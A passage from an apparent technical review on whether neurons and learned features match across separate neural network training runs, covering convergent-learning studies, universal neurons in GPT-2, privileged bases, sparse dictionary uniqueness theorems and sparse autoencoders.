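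The units of the smallest network are still not unique. Splitting a unit into two copies, each with half the product of incoming and outgoing lengths, gives a total of 4 + 4 = 8 in the example, the same as before. The table of inner products doesn't change either. One run may therefore have one copy of a feature while another has three. CKA between the two runs would be 1, but one-to-one matching would leave two units unmatched.

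## Whether individual neurons match across training runs

The theorems about ReLU layers guarantee matching units only for networks that agree almost exactly and have few redundant units. To find out how many units match in practice, researchers train several networks, record every unit's activations on the same inputs, and look for pairs of units in different networks whose activations rise and fall together.

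### Filters in image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The networks started from different weights and reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. For each of the five convolutional layers, Li and colleagues correlated every unit of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. Each unit is a channel, meaning one filter that the network applies at every position in the image.

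They then paired the units twice, once allowing several units to share a partner and once strictly one to one. Most units got the same partner both times. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, one network uses six filters to represent faces and the other uses five, so the sixth has to pair with an almost unrelated filter.

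In the first layer, the best neuron pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Deeper layers matched much less closely, as the third column of this table shows.

| Layer | Units | Units with no partner above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Error, penalty 10⁻³ | Error, penalty 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
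| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

The last three columns come from a looser comparison. Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. In the first two layers, a moderate penalty removed most of the weights but hardly raised the error. Predicting a unit took an average of 2.5 units in layer 2 and, with a slightly stronger penalty, 4.7 in layer 1. If corresponding layers in the two networks had differed by a random rotation, each prediction would have needed nearly all the units.

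Clustering these weights also revealed many-to-many matches. In one example, four units in one network and four in the other spanned the same four-dimensional space along different axes. So a filter with no one-to-one match may still be a mixture of a few filters in the other run.

The results for the deeper layers are harder to interpret. In layers 4 and 5, the map without a penalty did about as badly as the one with the strongest penalty, which presumably removed nearly all the weights. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features were unique to each network or the fitting had failed. They also had no baseline for how well units would match if the axes were arbitrary.

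### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) added such a baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five training runs of GPT-2 at each of two sizes and recorded the activations of the hidden neurons in the feed-forward blocks on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one run, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four runs. They then multiplied the activations of each layer in the other runs by a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation, and searched again. A neuron's excess correlation is the first correlation minus the second, averaged over the four runs, and they called the neuron universal if this was above 0.5.

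In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26 per cent) and higher in GPT2-small (4.16 per cent).

The cut-off is strict, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. A neuron whose best partner has a correlation of 0.7 fails the test if the rotated baseline is 0.25. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that the share of neurons that passed across five runs of GPT-2 Small rose from 2.4 per cent at a cut-off of 0.6 to 5.7 per cent at 0.5 and 11.3 per cent at 0.4. Neurons that fail the test can therefore still have something in common across runs, but a large majority of neurons have no close counterpart.

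Neurons that match well in one run tend to match well in all of them. Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron's best correlation in every run and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. Whether a neuron recurs therefore seems to depend on what it responds to rather than on which runs are compared.

Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. Many respond to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters each have a neuron that responds most to that letter. Others track the position in the text, a comma just before the current token, or medical writing. The inputs to the other neurons' activation functions usually have a nearly Gaussian distribution. Independent Gaussian variables of equal variance do not favour any set of axes, so these neurons may not be a preferred set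 of axes either.

The number of recurring features is smaller than the number of recurring neurons, because many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same network. GPT2-medium has 105 of these neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Very few near duplicates have nearly identical weights, so two of them may both respond to a frequent feature but differ on rarer ones.

Nandan and colleagues also followed the neurons through training, using 5 million tokens of text. At a cut-off of 0.5, the share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74 per cent a quarter of the way through training to 5.71 per cent at three quarters. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

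Their claim that universal neurons matter most to the model's predictions is less secure. They report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had minimal effect. Taken literally, this means that 94 per cent of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons hardly affect its predictions, which is very hard to believe. The paper mentions control neurons in its method, so the comparison may have used a smaller sample, but the paper does not give its size.

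Published counts of this kind appear to cover only models with up to a few hundred million parameters. A count requires several complete training runs that differ only in their seed, which are expensive for a large model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the universal share may fall as models grow, since it was lower in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small, but they don't settle the question. Pythia-160M is close to GPT2-small in size and also has a lower share than it, so size can't be the whole explanation.

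### Width, and straight paths between networks

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found that the average correlation between matched neurons in separately trained networks stayed nearly constant as the networks grew wider. They trained pairs of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the ten-class photographs of CIFAR-10, with different starting weights and data orders. The widest version had 32 times as many channels as the standard one. They paired the units one to one and averaged the correlation over all layers. One might expect wider networks to agree better, because wider layers offer more candidates for each match. With infinitely many units they would have to, because the randomness of the starting weights averages out, but the experiment tested only widths that people can train.

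Earlier experiments had seemed to point the other way. They concerned linear mode connectivity, which is the existence of a straight path of low loss between two trained networks. If the networks have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the path consists of the networks with weights

(1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α between 0 and 1.

The barrier is how far the loss or error along the path rises above its level at the ends. Even two identical networks can have a high barrier between them if their units are in a different order, because averaging then combines unrelated weights. Researchers therefore reorder one network's units to match the other's before drawing the path. According to Brown and colleagues, wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 had an error barrier below 2 per cent after this step. On ImageNet, the barrier fell with width but remained large.

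If wide networks learned the same neurons up to order, the path between them would be flat after reordering, but a flat path does not prove that they did. Brown and colleagues found two reasons to doubt it. The barrier also fell with width when they did not reorder the units. And when they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same norms, the loss of accuracy again shrank with width. A random network has no learned neurons to share, so the improvement must have another cause.

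A rough calculation shows how width alone can help. Take two networks with one hidden layer of n units and, for simplicity, no nonlinearity. One computes f = Σ aⱼwⱼᵀx and the other f′ = Σ a′ⱼw′ⱼᵀx. Halfway along the path, the output is

¼ (f + f′ + Σ aⱼw′ⱼᵀx + Σ a′ⱼwⱼᵀx).

Suppose both networks output 1 on some input, and each unit contributes 1/n. If the units of the two networks are unrelated, the terms in the two mixed sums have random signs, so each sum is only about 1/√n in size. The midpoint network therefore outputs 0.5, with an error of about 1/(2√n). The error is about 0.05 with 100 units and about 0.005 with 10,000. Halving every class score does not change which class scores highest. Brown and colleagues also recomputed the statistics the network uses to normalise its activations, which helps restore the lost scale.

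Suppose that reordering pairs each unit with one that partially agrees with it, so that each mixed sum is about r instead of 0. The midpoint output becomes (1 + r)/2, so the useful signal depends on how well the units match. The noise depends on the width n, so if n grows while r stays fixed, the path improves even though the neurons match no better. Brown and colleagues measured the same pattern in real networks and attribute it largely to wide networks' greater tolerance of noise.

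### Axes that matter but differ between runs

Brown and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones and found that, at all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks had a higher matched correlation than two trained ones. One explanation is that units with random weights mostly respond to mixtures of a few strong patterns in the images, such as overall brightness, and a wide layer is likely to contain something close to any such mixture. Training replaces these units with more specific ones, which are harder to match by chance, so the lower correlation need not mean that training drives networks apart. Still, if training led every run to the same specific units, the trained pairs would have scored higher.

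The axes might then be arbitrary, as they are in a linear network. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that was 92 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. They randomly rotated the first layer's preactivations, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to each later layer in turn.

The later layers could not undo the rotations. Accuracy fell significantly, and it fell further with each additional rotated layer. Rotating layers did about as much damage as replacing them with random, untrained ones. Rotating a single layer also raised the error, especially deep in the network. This agrees with the retraining experiments of Godfrey and colleagues, in which rotations did more harm than reordering and rescaling.

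So each network has a different privileged basis. A ReLU layer preserves useful distinctions only if its units switch on and off in useful places. Training arranges the units so that they do, and a random rotation destroys that arrangement. But another run can arrange its units differently and do just as well, like the two hand-built networks that solved XOR with different hidden units. The rotation experiment does not rule this out, because it froze a mixture of one network's existing features instead of letting the rotated layer learn new features that suited its axes.

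### Agreement above chance

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found more agreement in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report that axes are consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They conclude that the axes are not arbitrary and have practical advantages, such as keeping the number of active neurons low.

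In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) measured the agreement between networks. They trained four convolutional image classifiers twice each on ImageNet and compared the runs layer by layer, using linear maps, Procrustes alignment and one-to-one matching. To test whether the axes mattered, they randomly rotated one run's activations and matched the units again. The ranges below span the lowest- to the highest-scoring layer.

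| Network | Matched correlation, own axes | Matched correlation, one run rotated | Advantage of own axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

An advantage of 202 per cent means that the score with the network's own axes was about three times the rotated score. The axes of separate runs therefore have something in common. The effect was smaller in networks that learned without labels, where rotation lowered the mean score by 15 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, one layer of ResNet50 scored 3 per cent higher after rotation.

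Kapoor and colleagues describe these results as a strong one-to-one correspondence between neurons. That description fits the early layers, where the scores are highest. In the lowest-scoring layers, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 means that a unit accounts for only 4 to 9 per cent of its partner's variance. The results don't contradict those of Brown and colleagues, because a score can be well above the rotated baseline and still far below 1. Comparing scores with a rotated baseline tests whether the axes contain any shared information, while Brown and colleagues were looking for units that were the same up to order.

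Allowing a rotation improved the scores considerably, and allowing any linear map added only a little more. The runs therefore match far better in overall geometry than in individual units. This also suggests that Li and colleagues' linear maps failed in deeper layers because of how they were fitted, not because the features were unique. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, report that networks with different architectures, tasks and training data also match in this broader way. These networks represented natural images with a shared set of latent dimensions, which may be mixtures of many units.

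The evidence on untrained networks conflicts. Kapoor and colleagues found lower scores for untrained pairs than for trained ones on every measure. Training raised the mean Procrustes score by 145 per cent in the first half of the network and by 494 per cent in the second half. Width alone probably does not explain the difference from Brown and colleagues' result, because ResNet-20 at eight times its standard width has 128 to 512 channels per layer and ResNet18 has 64 to 512. The studies also used different data and architectures, and Kapoor and colleagues read each channel at only one position in the image. Neither study varied these choices one at a time against the untrained baseline, so the cause of the conflict is unknown.

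Kapoor and colleagues also found that most of the agreement appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off. They count this against Yamins and Nayebi's preferred explanation, that runs agree because a hard task has few good solutions, and think the architecture and image statistics matter more. But one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million images, so a network has already learned a good deal by the end of it. The measurement also used Procrustes scores, so it provides little evidence about when individual units come to match.

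### The dispute over vision transformers

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like the tokens of a text, have no privileged axes that separate runs share. They trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet several times and, at each layer, compared the runs' vectors for the class token, an extra token that collects information from all the patches. One-to-one matching gave statistically indistinguishable scores whether or not they had rotated one of the runs.

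They suggest that transformers keep more rotational freedom because their feed-forward blocks use GELU instead of ReLU, and because the penultimate layer often has no nonlinearity. The first reason does not fit the mathematics, since GELU leaves even less freedom than ReLU.

The choice of vectors explains the result better. A class token's vector at the end of a layer is part of the residual stream, but Yamins and Nayebi expect aligned axes inside the feed-forward blocks, where the GELU acts. On that account, there was no reason to expect a match in the vectors Kapoor and colleagues examined.

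The GPT-2 experiments support this reading. GPT-2's feed-forward blocks also use GELU, yet Gurnee and colleagues found hidden neurons that matched across runs far better than the rotated baseline. The argument about where to look is sound, but it does not show that most hidden units match, because only a small minority of neurons did. The class-token experiment did not measure the hidden feed-forward units of vision transformers. A direct test would compare those units in two models, with and without a rotation.

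### Freezing the early blocks

Neurons match better across training runs when the models share their early blocks. Brown and colleagues trained one model, copied its first few blocks into a second model, and froze them. They then trained the rest of the second model from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to significantly raise the matched correlation between the models, both for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

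They also joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, without reordering the units or adding an adapter. This is a demanding test because the upper layers work only if each coordinate means roughly what it meant in their own model. The ConvNeXt hybrids made fewer errors when the two models shared frozen blocks.

Skip connections are a plausible explanation. They carry the output of the frozen blocks forward, so the later blocks of both models start from the same vectors in the same coordinates. Brown and colleagues suspected that a fully linear residual stream was responsible. Standard ResNet-20 applies a ReLU after each skip connection, so they built a version without those ReLUs. The results were largely the same, which shows that the stream does not have to be linear. The experiment does not rule out the skip connections themselves, because both versions had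 them.

Part of the higher correlation may also come from the skip connections, which add the frozen blocks' output to later activations. That output is identical in both models, so it would raise the correlation between those activations even if the newly trained blocks had learned unrelated features. Measuring only the hidden units inside the later blocks would avoid this problem.

Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 at four and eight times its standard width. The matched correlation was about the same at both widths, although width accounted for some of the success in joining the models. As with straight paths between networks, the wider models were easier to combine, but their neurons were not more similar.

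## How sparsity selects features, and how it differs from low rank

An activation function makes the axes of a layer matter, but separate training runs can still put different features on those axes. Under the right conditions, a sparse code determines the features up to order and scale.

Rank is the number of dimensions that a whole dataset spans, while sparsity depends on how many coordinates are active for each input. Suppose that each of 100 inputs activates only one of 100 units, and a different one each time. The dataset has rank 100, so no narrower linear bottleneck could carry it without error. If instead every input is a combination s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ of two fixed vectors in 100 dimensions, the dataset has rank 2, but nearly every input has 100 active coordinates unless v₁ and v₂ line up with the axes.

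Every invertible linear map preserves rank, so a linear bottleneck can't select axes. Sparsity can, because almost any rotation destroys it. In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) rotated simulated data and compared the components that different methods found before and after. PCA still found the same components, but a method that looks for sparse, non-negative components found different ones.

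### More features than dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few features are active at a time. Researchers call this superposition. For example, a layer with two units can store three features as vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, one takes the inner product of the activations with that feature's vector.

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If features 2 and 3 are both active, the readings are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so both features appear at half their strength. If all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the layer's output is the same as when no feature is active.

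Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many dimensions superposition needs when at most k of m features are active. If later computation can decode the features in any way, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, a classical result from compressed sensing. If a single inner product has to recover each feature, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and they prove that no arrangement can do much better. For a million features with 10 active, and ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 115 and 1,400 dimensions.

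The linear case works because many random vectors can be nearly perpendicular to each other. If every pair has an inner product below ε/k, and no feature is stronger than 1, the other active features change any reading by at most ε. Adding a bias and an activation function to each reading does not significantly raise the number of features that can be read.

These results concern how many features fit, not whether two runs store the same ones. Garg and colleagues also show that a feature can be stored along one vector and read with another. The storage vectors of different features can be highly correlated, as long as each is nearly perpendicular to the reading vectors of the other features. High cosine similarity between two storage vectors is therefore weak evidence that they belong to the same feature.

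### Why sparsity breaks rotation

The vector (1, 0) has length 1, and the absolute values of its coordinates sum to 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1, but the sum rises to 1.41. This sum is never smaller than the vector's length, and equals it only when the vector lies on an axis. An L1 penalty, which penalizes this sum, can therefore distinguish axes that weight decay and squared error treat alike.

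A rotation applies to every input, so the axes that minimize an L1 penalty depend on the whole distribution. The table compares two independent variables of variance 1 before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| Distribution of each variable | Mean absolute sum, original axes | After rotation | Mean fourth power, original axes | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for 90% of inputs, otherwise ±√10 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 10 | 6.5 |
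| Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

For the sparse variables, rotation raises the absolute sum by a third, because most inputs with an active feature now use two coordinates instead of one. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian variables, because their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so no objective could recover the original axes. For uniform variables, the L1 penalty is lower on the rotated axes, so minimizing it selects the wrong ones.

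Independent component analysis (ICA) works for both sparse and uniform variables. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources and looks for components that are as independent as possible. As in σ-PCA, the shape of the distribution determines the axes. One common method gives every direction the same variance, then chooses the rotation that makes the components least Gaussian. In the table's terms, this rotation moves the fourth power as far as possible from 3, upwards for the sparse variables and downwards for the uniform ones. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, note that such algorithms provably recover linearly mixed sources if the sources are not Gaussian. The order, sign and scale of the sources remain undetermined.

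Sparsity is thus one way for data to be non-Gaussian, and ICA can use it. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) took 64 wave patterns, each 8 × 8 pixels, combined 8 at a time, and added noise. A standard ICA algorithm recovered all 64, with errors that grew with the noise. But standard ICA finds at most as many components as the data have dimensions, so it can't recover features in superposition.

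### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse dictionary learning has no such limit. It assumes that each data point is y = Aa, where the m columns of A are the features and at most k entries of a are nonzero. Both A and the codes a are unknown. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) ask when any solution y = Bb with equally sparse codes must match the original up to the order and scale of the features.

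Suppose two features are active in each input. All inputs that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, but this plane alone doesn't determine the directions of the two features. Any two vectors that span the plane would fit equally well, and a rank-2 bottleneck leaves the same ambiguity. But the inputs that use features 1 and 3 lie in another plane, which intersects the first along the direction of feature 1.

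The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. If enough inputs use the same k features of A, at least k of those inputs must also share a set of k features in B. Both sets then span the same subspace. Intersecting such subspaces gives smaller ones and eventually single lines, so B must contain the same directions as A. As with three-way arrays, the features become identifiable because they recur in different combinations.

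The theorem requires A to satisfy the spark condition, which means two different k-sparse codes never give the same data point. If m is at least 2k, this is equivalent to every set of 2k columns being linearly independent. The condition is weak because almost every matrix with at least 2k rows meets it, however many columns it has. The three vectors in the plane satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because activating features 2 and 3 gives the same point as activating feature 1 with strength −1.

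The number of samples that the proofs need is much less encouraging.

| Result | 10 features, 2 active | 100 features, 5 active |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes that works for every suitable A | 4,050 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes for a given A | 135 | 4.5 × 10⁸ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, noise allowed | 460 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |

The formulas are k·C², (k + 1)·C and m(k − 1)·C + m, where C is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. All three numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Hillar and Sommer report that dictionary learning succeeds in computer experiments with less data than their bounds require, and Garfinkle and Hillar found in small simulations that a small fraction of the number their formula gives was nearly always enough.

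Garfinkle and Hillar also reduced the number of different combinations of features that must occur. Their condition is that, for every feature, the combinations containing it share no other feature. If 100 features form a 10 × 10 grid and each input activates features from a single row or column, then 20 of the roughly 17 trillion possible combinations of 10 features are enough, because each feature is the only one that its row and column share.

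Their main result bounds the effect of noise. If every sample's reconstruction error is at most ε, and ε is below a certain threshold, the recovered features differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε, after reordering and rescaling. For language models, nearly equal output distributions give no such guarantee. The constant can be large, though, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute it in general. The guarantee can also fail when ε is above the threshold. For example, if two perpendicular features of length 1 occur one at a time, a dictionary can replace both with their average at an error of 0.71 per sample. A training run that allows errors this large could merge the two features.

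The guarantees do not require knowing the exact number of features. In the grid example, a dictionary with 10 extra columns is guaranteed to contain at least 90 of the 100 true features. With more samples, the guarantees also cover an objective that minimises the total number of nonzero entries instead of limiting the number for each input.

These theorems give structural identifiability, and therefore statistical identifiability, but only for data that have a sparse code of this form. They also apply only to solutions and do not guarantee that training reaches one. Sparse dictionary learning usually has a non-convex loss, and Hillar and Sommer leave open when an algorithm is guaranteed to reach a solution.

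### Sparse codes behind a linear bottleneck

A sparse code can remain unique after a linear bottleneck. Suppose the data are x = Ψa with sparse a, and a matrix Φ compresses them to y = Φx. Then y = (ΦΨ)a, so the compressed data have the same sparse codes as the original data but a different dictionary. If ΦΨ satisfies the spark condition and there are enough samples, any successful dictionary learner recovers a from y without access to x or Φ.

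Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with 16 × 16 pixel patches from natural photographs. They used a random matrix to halve the number of dimensions before dictionary learning, and the learned columns looked like noise. But when they correlated the learned codes with the original patches, the familiar edge-like patterns reappeared.

If two networks pass the same sparse features through different linear maps, their dictionaries could look unrelated even though each feature is active on the same inputs in both. Comparing activations would reveal this agreement, which cosine similarity between dictionary columns would miss.

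### Non-negative features in contrastive learning

Requiring coordinates to be non-negative can also fix the axes. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The usual losses depend only on inner products between these vectors, so rotating all the vectors together does not change the loss. Wang and colleagues add a ReLU to the network's output and otherwise keep the same loss.

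Their theory assumes that each image belongs, with some probability, to one or more of m hidden classes, and that the two copies in a pair are independent draws from the same class. For one version of the loss, they show that training amounts to finding a matrix F, with one row per image, whose inner products FFᵀ match a fixed table of how often two images form a pair. With m output units, one solution Φ has a unit for each class, and each unit is active in proportion to the probability that the image belongs to its class.

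Any other solution has the same inner products, so it must be ΦT for some rotation or reflection T. Wang and colleagues rule out everything but a permutation by assuming that each class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. That image's row in Φ has a single positive entry, so its row in ΦT is a positive multiple of one row of T. The entries of ΦT must be non-negative, so the entries of that row of T must be too. This holds for every class, so T has no negative entries. Its rows are also perpendicular, and two non-negative rows can be perpendicular only if they are never positive in the same column. T has as many rows as columns, so each row has exactly one positive entry, and T is a permutation.

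Images that belong to only one class fix the axes. Suppose instead that there are two equally common classes, and every image belongs to each with a probability of at least 20 per cent. All the vectors then lie at least 14 degrees from both axes, so any rotation of less than 14 degrees keeps them non-negative.

The number of units also matters. If the layer has more units than there are classes, a run can split a class's unit φ into two units, 0.8φ and 0.6φ, without changing the inner products, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surplus units can stay at zero, but this is only one of the optimal solutions. In practice, training may avoid most splitting. When they used the ten CIFAR-10 labels as the classes, most of the activation fell on ten units.

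Wang and colleagues checked the assumption of exclusive images by counting active units on CIFAR-10. About 70 per cent of images activated fewer than 20 units, and 16 images activated only 2, the lowest count. They consider the assumption approximately true. Strictly, an exclusive image should activate only one unit, and none did, though the second unit in those 16 images could be a split copy or the result of imperfect training.

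The ReLU made the features much sparser and more specific. In their main comparison, about 90 per cent of units were zero for any one image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced no zeros. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they scored each unit by how much information it carries that the other units do not. The average score of the top 100 units rose from 0.69 to 3.87, but the average over all units rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. Accuracy with a linear classifier rose slightly, from 68.7 to 69.4 per cent.

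Another experiment gives good evidence that the axes matter. Keeping a random quarter of the 2,048 units reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, as one would expect if information is spread evenly over arbitrary axes. Doing the same to the non-negative model reduced its accuracy by 4.6 points on the reported averages, but keeping the quarter with the highest average activation did not reduce it at all. These results describe the units of individual models and do not show that separate runs learn the same units.

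### Zeros without a reward for sparsity

A ReLU produces zeros whether or not they are useful. If preactivations are symmetric around zero, half of the outputs are zero, and for Gaussian preactivations this remains true after any rotation, so the zeros do not favour particular axes. An objective that rewards sparsity does favour particular axes, because codes with fewer or smaller active coordinates score better under it.

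In non-negative contrastive learning, the loss rewards sparsity by pushing the inner product of unrelated images' representations towards zero. If coordinates can be negative, positive and negative terms can cancel even when every coordinate is active, but the inner product of non-negative vectors is zero only when they have no active unit in common.

Wang and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty without the ReLU. On CIFAR-10, it left only 0.03 per cent of coordinates at zero, compared with 69.65 per cent for the non-negative version, and accuracy was 1.4 points lower. But they counted a coordinate as zero only if it was smaller than 0.00001, and ordinary gradient steps shrink values without usually bringing them that close to zero. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty produced few exact zeros, but it may not show that the codes were spread over many large coordinates.

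### Non-negativity with an energy cost

Whittington and colleagues show that non-negativity can select axes even when the code is not sparse. They wanted to explain why many neurons in the brain each respond to a single property of the world, such as location. In their model, neurons encode independent factors that each vary between −a and a with mean 0. A neuron's activity is a weighted sum of these factors plus a constant baseline. Activity can't be negative, and the total variance over all neurons is fixed. The energy is the mean squared activity.

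The activity of a neuron with weights m₁ and m₂ can fall as low as −a(|m₁| + |m₂|) before the baseline is added, so the baseline must be at least a(|m₁| + |m₂|). The neuron's variance depends only on m₁² + m₂². For a given variance, the baseline and therefore the energy are lowest when |m₁| + |m₂| is lowest, which happens when one weight is zero. This is the same comparison as between (1, 0) and its rotated version, applied to weights instead of activations.

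For factors that are uniform between −1 and 1, a neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.6 needs a baseline of 1.4 and has a mean squared activity of 2.29. A neuron with weights 1 and 0 needs a baseline of 1 and has a mean squared activity of 1.33. Despite its lower mean squared activity, the second neuron is active for almost every input, so its code contains almost no zeros.

The argument requires the factors to be independent, because only then do they sometimes reach their worst combination. If the second factor always equals the first, the mixed neuron's activity is 0.2 times the factor plus a baseline, and mixing no longer requires high activity. Simulations of a rodent navigating among objects fit this argument. Separate groups of model neurons represented the animal's location and the objects when the objects moved between environments, but the patterns for location became distorted around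 the objects when they always stayed in the same places.

A second theorem covers networks that receive only a mixture of the factors and must reconstruct it linearly. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the original proof, and the corrected theorem has more assumptions than the published one. The activities must be a linear function of the factors, the squared size of the readout weights must be fixed, and the mixture must preserve angles between factors. Without the fixed size, a network could always halve its activities and double its readout weights, so no code would have the lowest energy.

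In experiments by Whittington and colleagues with six uniformly distributed factors, each hidden neuron in small linear networks specialised in a single factor only when training combined non-negativity with penalties on both activities and weights. Neurons in every layer of deeper ReLU networks also specialised in single factors when the inputs were a linear mixture of the factors. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later layers separated them.

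They also report that sparsity constraints did not separate the factors, and conclude that ReLU helps through non-negativity rather than sparsity. That conclusion may be specific to their data, because the factors were uniform. For uniform variables, an L1 penalty is lower for a rotated code, as the comparison of distributions above shows. For factors that are usually zero, the same penalty would be lower for a code whose axes match the factors.

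Even the ideal code does not determine how many neurons represent each factor, because neurons can be duplicated without increasing the training objective, as in ReLU networks with weight decay.

### Where uniqueness fails

Sparsity can't separate features that always occur together. If two features are active on the same inputs with independently varying strengths, the data determine only the plane they span, and any two directions in that plane give an equally sparse code. If their strengths instead keep a fixed ratio, the data contain only one direction, and the sparsest dictionary merges the two features into one.

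Sparsity can also fail to identify features when too many of them lie in the same subspace. Suppose three features point in different directions within one plane, and any two can be active together. Any two non-parallel vectors in the plane can produce every point in it, so a training run can replace the three features with any other three directions in the plane. As in a linear bottleneck, only the plane is identifiable.

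Overlap between features does not always cause this problem. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six features, where feature 6's direction is the sum of the directions of features 1, 3 and 5. Activating features 1 and 3 then gives the same vector as activating feature 6 and subtracting feature 5, which violates the spark condition. But if only neighbouring features occur together (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on round to 6 with 1), the dictionary is still unique.

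With too few samples, a dictionary can memorise the data. If it has as many columns as samples, it can store each sample as its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly with one active coordinate. Two runs on the same data might agree on these features, but runs on different samples would not.

The sparsity level can allow too many active coordinates or too few. Suppose three perpendicular features e₁, e₂ and e₃ occur one at a time, but the code may use two coordinates per input. A dictionary with columns e₁ + e₂, e₂ and e₃ then reconstructs the inputs as well as the true one, because subtracting its second column from its first gives e₁. Minimising the total number of active coordinates would rule out this dictionary, because it needs two coordinates for e₁ and the true one needs only one.

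If the sparsity limit is too strict, the code may combine features that ought to be separate. For example, each image might show one shape that is either red or blue and either a circle or a square, with each property contributing a fixed vector. The natural dictionary has four features, two of which are active in each image. But a dictionary of "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square" also has four features and reconstructs every image exactly, with only one feature active at a time. Minimising the number of active features therefore selects the combined ones. The uniqueness theorems exclude this case because they require the strengths of the active features to vary independently, so that inputs with the same two features fill a plane instead of a single line.

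## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the same features

The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries apply to data that have an exact sparse code. Nobody knows whether the activations of a language model do, but researchers look for such a code with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes the activation vector h of one layer in a trained network and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

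The code z usually has many times more coordinates than h, and the nonlinearity σ sets most of z's coordinates to zero. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a weighted sum of a few columns of W_dec, plus a constant vector. In this section, a feature is one coordinate of z together with its column of W_dec.

The original version uses a ReLU for σ and minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus an L1 penalty on z. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coordinates. If the encoder produces (3, 1, −2, 0.5) before σ, a ReLU gives (3, 1, 0, 0.5) and TopK with k = 1 gives (3, 0, 0, 0). Developers normally fix the decoder columns at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate. With lengths fixed, two SAEs with the same features can differ only in the order of those features.

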